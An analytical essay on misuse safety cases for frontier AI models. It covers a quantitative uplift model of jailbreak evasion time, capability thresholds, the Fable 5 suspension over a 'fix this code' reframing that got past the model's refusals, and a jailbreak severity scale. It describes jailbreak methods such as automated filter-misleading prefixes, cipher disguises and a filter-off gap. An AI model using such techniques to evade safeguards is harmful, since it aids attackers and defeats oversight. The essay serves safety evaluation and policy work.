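To judge whether 50 hours is enough to deter attackers, the developer needs what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The model starts by applying the expected-loss formula to one year's attempts. An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they work, so the average chance depends on how long attackers persist. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist, and how the chance of success grows with time without an assistant. The experts then use tests of the unprotected assistant to estimate how much faster that chance would grow with its help.

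Safeguards slow the attacker down again. Suppose an attacker makes Q requests a month and needs E(r) months in total to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

chance with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) months = chance without safeguards after r/Q months

Someone who needed six months with the unprotected assistant now needs six months plus the evasion time. The model's output is the annual harm with the protected assistant minus the annual harm with no assistant. (The paper's formula for harm with no assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one, which must be a slip.)

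### An example with invented numbers

Suppose ten people a year begin an attempt, and half of those still working give up every two months. Anyone who finishes the work has a 1% chance of carrying out an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Finishing takes 16 months of full-time work with no assistant, or six months and 40 requests with an unprotected one. If nobody ever gave up, expected harm would be 10 × 1% × $10 billion, or $1 billion a year. If finishing takes t months, only a share 2^(−t/2) of the attackers last that long, so expected harm is

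$1 billion × 2^(−t/2)

If getting each request past the safeguards takes eight hours, including time lost to bans, then forty requests take 320 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

| Situation | Months to finish | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 16 | $4 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 6 | $125 million | $121 million |
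| Safeguards that take 2 months to evade | 8 | $63 million | $59 million |
| Safeguards that take 4 months to evade | 10 | $31 million | $27 million |
| Safeguards that take 8 months to evade | 14 | $8 million | $4 million |

If T is $50 million a year, safeguards that take two months to evade are too weak. Doubling the evasion time to four months cuts the added harm by slightly more than half and brings it below T. Once evasion takes more than ten months, the assistant no longer saves any time. The formula would then make the added harm negative, but a sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so the developer should count it as zero.

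The benefit depends on how quickly attackers give up. If half of them gave up every year instead of every two months, doubling the evasion time would cut the added harm only from $233 million to $164 million.

Anthropic's challenge suggests a less reassuring evasion time. At the speed of its four successful testers, an attacker would need about 50 hours for the first eight requests and three hours for each of the other 32, or 146 hours in total. That is less than a month's work and leaves $87 million of added harm. The testers were skilled and faced an early version of the filters, so a novice would normally be slower, unless someone had published a working method.

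The model also assumes that the assistant doesn't change how many people try. If ten more people a year made an attempt because the assistant made success look possible, the added harm with the stronger safeguards would be $59 million, the same as with the weaker safeguards and no extra attackers.

### Acting before the forecast crosses T

Safeguards can weaken after release, because far more people then look for jailbreaks. The developer in the example case therefore keeps the red team working while the model is available. If the uplift model forecasts that risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

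The month is arbitrary, but a developer can check whether it is short enough. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. Risk rose quickly and eventually levelled off, but with their example settings it took three months to cross T, so a developer who reacted within one month would be in time. The developer has this time only because a novice may need months to complete an attempt, even with full access to the assistant.

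This reasoning fails if attackers can get what they need quickly. In the model, attackers benefit from only a fixed number of answers a day. But an attacker who expects a jailbreak to stop working could ask all 40 questions in the first week and keep the answers, even if access is restricted three weeks later. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might quickly get a detailed plan and then carry it out without the AI, though it thinks months of repeated advice would be far more useful. Clymer and colleagues accept that their case is hard to make where a few requests are enough to cause great harm, and they leave threats that develop within days for future work.

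The same assumption affects how reassuring Anthropic's own forecast is. In 2025 the company expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would frustrate someone who needs advice every day for months, but someone who needs one long session would only have to wait about a week. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said in February that the company had found no publicly known universal jailbreak of the upgraded filters since their launch the previous May.

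Repairs can be quick in principle. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could train a new filter on variations of known attacks in under an hour and test it in one or two more, although deploying it could take days. In one trial, retraining cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of harmless questions the filter blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of science questions. By February 2026, however, the company admitted that repairing the jailbreaks its testers had found privately was taking longer than it had hoped.

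### Capability thresholds

A full safety case takes a lot of work, so developers need a rule for when a model requires one. Their safety frameworks use capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs heavier safeguards. As Clymer and colleagues note, OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to its "high risk" threshold, and Anthropic soon afterwards turned on stronger safeguards for a new model.

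The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and rules for regular risk reports. Anthropic says on its web page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026) that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

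One of the recommended thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known type. If a model exceeds it, its developer should present a strong argument that the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation does not quantify "significantly".

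Anthropic has used measurements to decide whether a model is near a threshold. In one trial, novices spent two days planning how to obtain a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had an unprotected Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was below the trial's limit of 2.8, but the company gave the model stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It has since required these safeguards for every model with similar or greater general ability. This caution is sensible when the measurement is uncertain and the possible loss is very large.

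Developers can also change their thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, but since May 2026 it has covered only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its models may give significant help to relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. A limit on expected harm would be harder to redefine in this way, although a developer could still adjust the estimates behind it.

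### How much of the case Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published data for several steps of the method but not the calculation that joins them. In its 2025 report, it calls its approach "largely qualitative" and argues that nobody can yet base an estimate of this risk on solid statistics. It identifies the most likely routes to harm and argues that its safeguards put significant obstacles in the way, but it doesn't set a T. In its February 2026 report, it rates the risk from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible", without giving a figure.

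The August 2026 report went further for new types of weapon. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Its overall estimates ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade. These figures estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much the risk falls with each extra hour a jailbreak takes. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report treats weapons less formally than models that act against their developers' wishes.

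### Guesses about rare disasters

The highest of the August estimates is 400 times the lowest, which shows how much a safety case can depend on expert judgement. If the catastrophe cost $13.8 trillion, one estimate of the output the world lost to COVID-19, the expected loss would be between about $69 million and $28 billion a year. If T lies in that range, whether the model counts as safe to release depends on which estimate is used.

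Records of past misuse aren't enough to estimate expected harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, but it covers only selected cases, and nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed.

Experts also disagree about how much an attacker can learn from text. Some think laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing it, so they expect novices to fail even with good instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute this, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success makes it hard to defend a success rate of zero for novices, but it doesn't show how often others would fail.

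Uplift trials are the best available check on these judgements, because they compare people with and without the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which one group of novices used several leading models on biosecurity tasks and another used only ordinary web search. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely include such a comparison. These reports show that a model gave a harmful answer, but not how much the answer added to what a search engine would have found.

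A developer can lean towards caution, but doubling its guesses for the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success makes the estimate of expected harm eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overcautious evaluations may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. Publishing a range, with the assumptions behind each end, would at least show which guess matters most.

### Attacks the red team misses

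The case requires red-teamers to be better at evading safeguards than the average novice. That may not be enough, because a novice can copy the best jailbreak published anywhere. In an earlier Anthropic exercise, 405 invited testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. In the later public challenge, some participants did get answers to every question, although the two tests are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz says the August 2026 report suggests that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that relied only on its own staff and its bounty programme would therefore have overestimated how long evasion takes.

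The list of requests can miss attacks too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. If the experts write only openly harmful requests, the red team will measure how hard it is to get past a filter that a careful attacker might never trigger.

Some attackers may find a way around the safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors exchanged some 133 million messages with its models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs. The Next Web reports that the company later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Red-teaming the ordinary product would not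 have revealed this gap. In the invented example, if one attacker in four found such a gap, the added harm would rise from $27 million to $51 million, however well the safeguards worked against everyone else. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the safeguards stay in place, such as results from test requests sent regularly through every route to the model.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

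In its 2025 report, Anthropic took some reassurance from signs that jailbreaks make a model less useful. In a small trial, novices who used a jailbroken model to plan how to obtain a virus did no better than those with only the internet, while those with an unprotected model did much better. Each group had only eight people, and Anthropic cautioned that the result might not hold for other jailbreaks.

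It seems not to hold for newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, but Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. One reason is that many jailbreaks disguise the request in a cipher, which a weak model may fail to decode.

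Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack that was best at evading Anthropic's filters, did very little damage to most models' scores. It uses an automated search to find text that misleads the filter when placed before a question, without changing the question itself. It got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's filters and reduced Opus 4.6's score by 2%. Text that was better at misleading the filter did not make the answers any worse.

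Jailbreaks reduced the model's performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, a few jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average. Performance might also fall on a long weapons project, but Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on it. In the invented example, a developer that assumed a jailbroken assistant would save attackers only half as much time would estimate the added harm at $7 million instead of $59 million. It would then wrongly release a model with safeguards that take two months to evade.

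### When open-weight models change the baseline

The uplift model subtracts the harm that would occur anyway without the assistant, so the result depends on what else attackers can use. Suppose somebody releases an open-weight model that lets attackers finish in nine months with no safeguards to evade. Expected harm without the assistant rises from $4 million to $44 million a year. The assistant whose safeguards take two months to evade now adds only $18 million and passes the test, although it is no safer than before and the world is more dangerous.

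If every developer reasons this way, each can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic's 2025 report avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools that attackers had in 2023. Its 2026 reports instead give two ratings, one for the risk the company adds to that already posed by other developers' models, and one for the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The first rating is more useful for deciding whether withholding a model would prevent any harm, and the second for deciding how much risk society should accept from the industry.

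A developer that releases a model's weights can't use this safety case, because it can't ban accounts, update filters on other people's computers or withdraw the model when a forecast approaches T. It would have to show that the model is safe without any safeguards, either because it gives attackers too little help or because society has become better at preventing attacks and limiting their damage. Clymer and colleagues leave such arguments out of their case, but their formula can include the second one. In the example, the unprotected assistant adds $121 million a year in expected harm, so better defences would have to cut the damage from each attack by almost 60% to bring the total below $50 million.

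## The Claude Fable 5 suspension and grading jailbreaks by severity

In the example safety case, a developer whose safeguards weaken has a month to repair them. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Claude Fable 5 after hearing of one jailbreak. The government considered the jailbreak a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor, and they had no agreed scale for judging its severity.

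### Released, withdrawn and restored

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before attackers can use them. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are filters that pass dangerous hacking requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions involved no handover to the weaker model.

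Government testers, outside companies and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. They did find weaknesses. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

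Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found another way past the safeguards. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that some of the code had publicly known flaws and the rest had flaws planted for the test. The researchers then turned the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several steps and some manual work.

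Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

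The government gave its 90-minute ultimatum on 12 June, and a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

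On 26 June the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which include telling the government about malicious activity (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman).

### What the jailbreak reached

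Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Outside experts mostly agreed that the finding was minor. Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable 5 finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information" (GeekWire). More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

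The government's stated concern was broader than Amazon's report. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the same department, carries out such evaluations. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access.

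Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. People familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had also raised concerns about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the answers it produced, while officials seem to have judged it by what the model could do without its safeguards. Their concern was reasonable, because one bypass is some evidence that others exist, and the next might expose abilities that no weaker model has. A suspension is also easier to reverse than a cyberattack. But running the same requests through other models would quickly have shown how little this jailbreak added to what they could already do. Unless the government's evaluation found something worse, the public evidence could justify a short pause for checking but not 19 days offline.

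### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so a differently worded request might get through more often. An attacker can also try many times, although Anthropic expects any information that still gets through to be too limited to help.

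The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If, for example, programmers sent Fable 5 ten million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one more in every thousand, 10,000 more requests a day would go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already found that Opus 4.8 could identify the flaws in Amazon's report, so for this technique the new classifier may do little more than change which Claude model answers.

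### The safety margin

Anthropic had meant to block some requests of this kind even though it thought they were harmless. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, so that a small bypass doesn't reach anything dangerous. The company calls this buffer a safety margin.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and requests become harmful at 70. If the classifier blocks everything above 65, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 10 lets through requests with true scores of up to 75, some of them harmful. If it blocks everything above 50, the same disguise lets through nothing with a true score above 60, but honest users also lose answers to all requests scoring between 50 and 65.

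Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It classes jailbreaks as minor, narrow harmful or universal. Minor ones mostly stay inside the margin, while narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were minor.

A safety margin resembles a certified radius, but no proof limits how far a disguise can lower a request's apparent danger. Boundary Point Jailbreaking might get a harmful request past the whole margin, so other safeguards have to deal with such attacks. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks after they happen. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of the model in its July tests.

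### Four categories of use

In a second post, published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic describes what its cyber classifiers are meant to block. Nearly every hacking skill is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the company sorts requests by how much they help each side and how much harm they could cause.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block everything |
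| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to users it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow; any block is a mistake |

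Defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software to test it. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because they can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks. It is more permissive about finding flaws, since knowing about a flaw usually helps defenders, who can repair it, more than attackers.

Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained fits the two lower categories. The exploit demonstration is harder to place, because Anthropic calls the whole finding routine defensive work, but its list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, with no exception for exploits that weaker models can write.

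The wide margin also affects people with no interest in hacking. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes how using Fable 5 to research an article on jailbreaks triggered a classifier, and the conversation switched to Opus 4.8.

### Access for trusted users

Anthropic may not be able to tell from a prompt alone whether its sender is a defender or an attacker, so it uses tiered access. Trusted organisations get Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards, while everyone else gets Fable 5. This gives selected defenders the model's full ability without offering it to every attacker who can open an account.

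The protection depends on who gets onto the list. Herrera and Nolan report that access to an earlier Mythos model began with 12 launch partners, then expanded to about 40 more American companies and later to a further 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China.

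Giving more partners access helps more defenders but also gives an attacker more ways in. If each partner had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking its access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 11% with 12 partners and 80% with 160. Anthropic can reduce the damage by monitoring how partners use the model and cutting off any that misuse it, but a thief who acts quickly may get what they want before being cut off.

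The government has since encouraged other developers to release models in stages. At its request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, as Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes, but OpenAI objected to making the process permanent. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict models whose developers don't follow the scheme, which makes it less voluntary.

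### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. A grade comes from scores on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
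|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Help that weaker models also give | Expert-level output with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | A single flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two simple prompts |
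| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | A technique already public |

The first and third axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak could therefore be hard to operate but give an expert hacker a lot of help.

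If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the grade is CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have received this grade. "Fix this code" is very easy to use and now publicly known, but neither fact would have raised the grade.

In all other cases, the sum of the four scores sets a provisional grade. Judgement can then raise the grade but never lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are an especially dangerous output, the lack of a quick fix, and a combination with other jailbreaks that makes each of them worse. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes examples of graded jailbreaks, such as a public prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, graded CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials, graded CJS-0.

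### The same output at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how a grade can change. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is graded CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, even though the model's output is essentially the same in both cases.

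The lower grade makes sense for Log4Shell because defenders have had years to repair their systems. But capability gain also falls when attackers can get the same help elsewhere, as the added harm does in the example safety case. Suppose Fable 5 and a rival model can both find a class of very difficult flaws, and both block requests to do so. A jailbreak that unlocks this ability in Fable 5 would receive a high grade. If the rival's developer then removed its safeguards, the same jailbreak would drop to CJS-0, even though attackers would have more help than before.

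Fable 5's own filters could loosen in the same way. Finding a flaw counts as high-risk only if other widely available models can't find it, so a careless competitor can move the task into the low-risk category by releasing a model that can.

A relative grade is still right for deciding whether to withdraw a single model. To track the danger from the whole industry, developers could also publish a grade measured against the tools available on a fixed date, much as Anthropic's 2025 report compared its models with the tools available in 2023.

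### Adding up the axes

Expected loss is a product, because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing does no harm however many people know it. Adding the scores still ranks jailbreaks by the product of the four factors if each extra point on any axis multiplies risk by the same amount. The scores then work as logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. The rule about zero capability gain fits this reading, because one factor of zero makes the whole product zero.

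The sum misleads when a point on one axis matters more than a point on another. Suppose, for illustration, that every axis runs from 0 to 4:

| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds one unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives slight help with several common attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The second jailbreak's total score is twice the first's, although the first could do far more damage. Scores on each axis are also capped, so a flaw that threatens a thousand hospitals may score no higher than one that threatens ten.

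A grader can correct such cases by raising the grade, and Anthropic's first example of when to do so is a critical new flaw in widely used software. But this makes the grades of the most dangerous jailbreaks depend on individual judgement, which a shared scale was supposed to make less necessary. Publishing all four scores beside the grade would at least let others see when one of them is extreme.

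Discoverability can also change overnight. If someone posted the hospital jailbreak online, its total would rise from 5 to 9 with no change to the technique. A developer that had given it low priority because few people knew about it might then have no time to repair it. Developers would be safer planning repairs around a second grade, calculated on the assumption that the technique will leak.

### Who does the grading

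The rule against lowering a grade doesn't stop a developer from choosing low scores from the start, and a zero for capability gain is enough to decide the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have a reason to do this, because they like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers, and admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation.

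Reporting a jailbreak is often difficult too. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is better, because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. But it pays nothing, and Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical jailbreaks is much more secretive.

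Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want developers to let an independent expert hear appeals against a grade. For the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would take reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at the same time and publish statistics. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and grade it for universality, depth, danger and spread. Depth is a useful addition because it separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working throughout a long task with tools. The government's response would get stricter as the grade rises, from asking for a patch to requiring identity checks or cutting off public access.

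Government graders would know about classified threats that a private body could not see, but they might not be neutral. By June 2026 the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, so even a fair assessment would have looked suspect to the company's supporters. An independent clearing house seems better for routine grading, with the government free to raise a grade if it explains why.

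### Lessons from scoring software flaws

Anthropic compares its scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for about two decades. CVSS gave companies and governments a common way to describe severity, but many used the score alone to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found repairing flaws in that order worked no better than choosing them at random. A severe flaw may never be attacked, or may sit in a program that outsiders can't reach.

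Security teams have since added other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days, and can help a company cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency has also stopped tying federal repair deadlines to CVSS scores and now uses a decision method that considers circumstances.

The CJS scale avoids one weakness of CVSS by comparing each jailbreak with the tools attackers already have. However, its basic scores do not account for whether criminals are using the jailbreak or what the jailbroken model can do where it is deployed. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that controls a company's servers. Whoever deploys the model would have to adjust the score for these factors, and Resilient Cyber warns that most organisations never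 did so for CVSS.

Resilient Cyber also raises the concern that each developer will invent its own scale. The software-security group OWASP is already drafting a scale that covers many kinds of AI flaw. The newsletter's writer, a founding member of that project, suggests merging the efforts at OWASP or a similar body.

### Changes since July

Anthropic has since narrowed some of its margins. It adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it than at launch. Claude Opus 5, a later model, hands cyber requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. If that leaves the model less able to help an attacker, a narrower margin is reasonable.

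On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Widening the safety margin would have been a milder step, but it would block more legitimate requests, and a universal jailbreak could still get past it. The pause also withholds the new models' harmless uses, and it does nothing about models that are already public.
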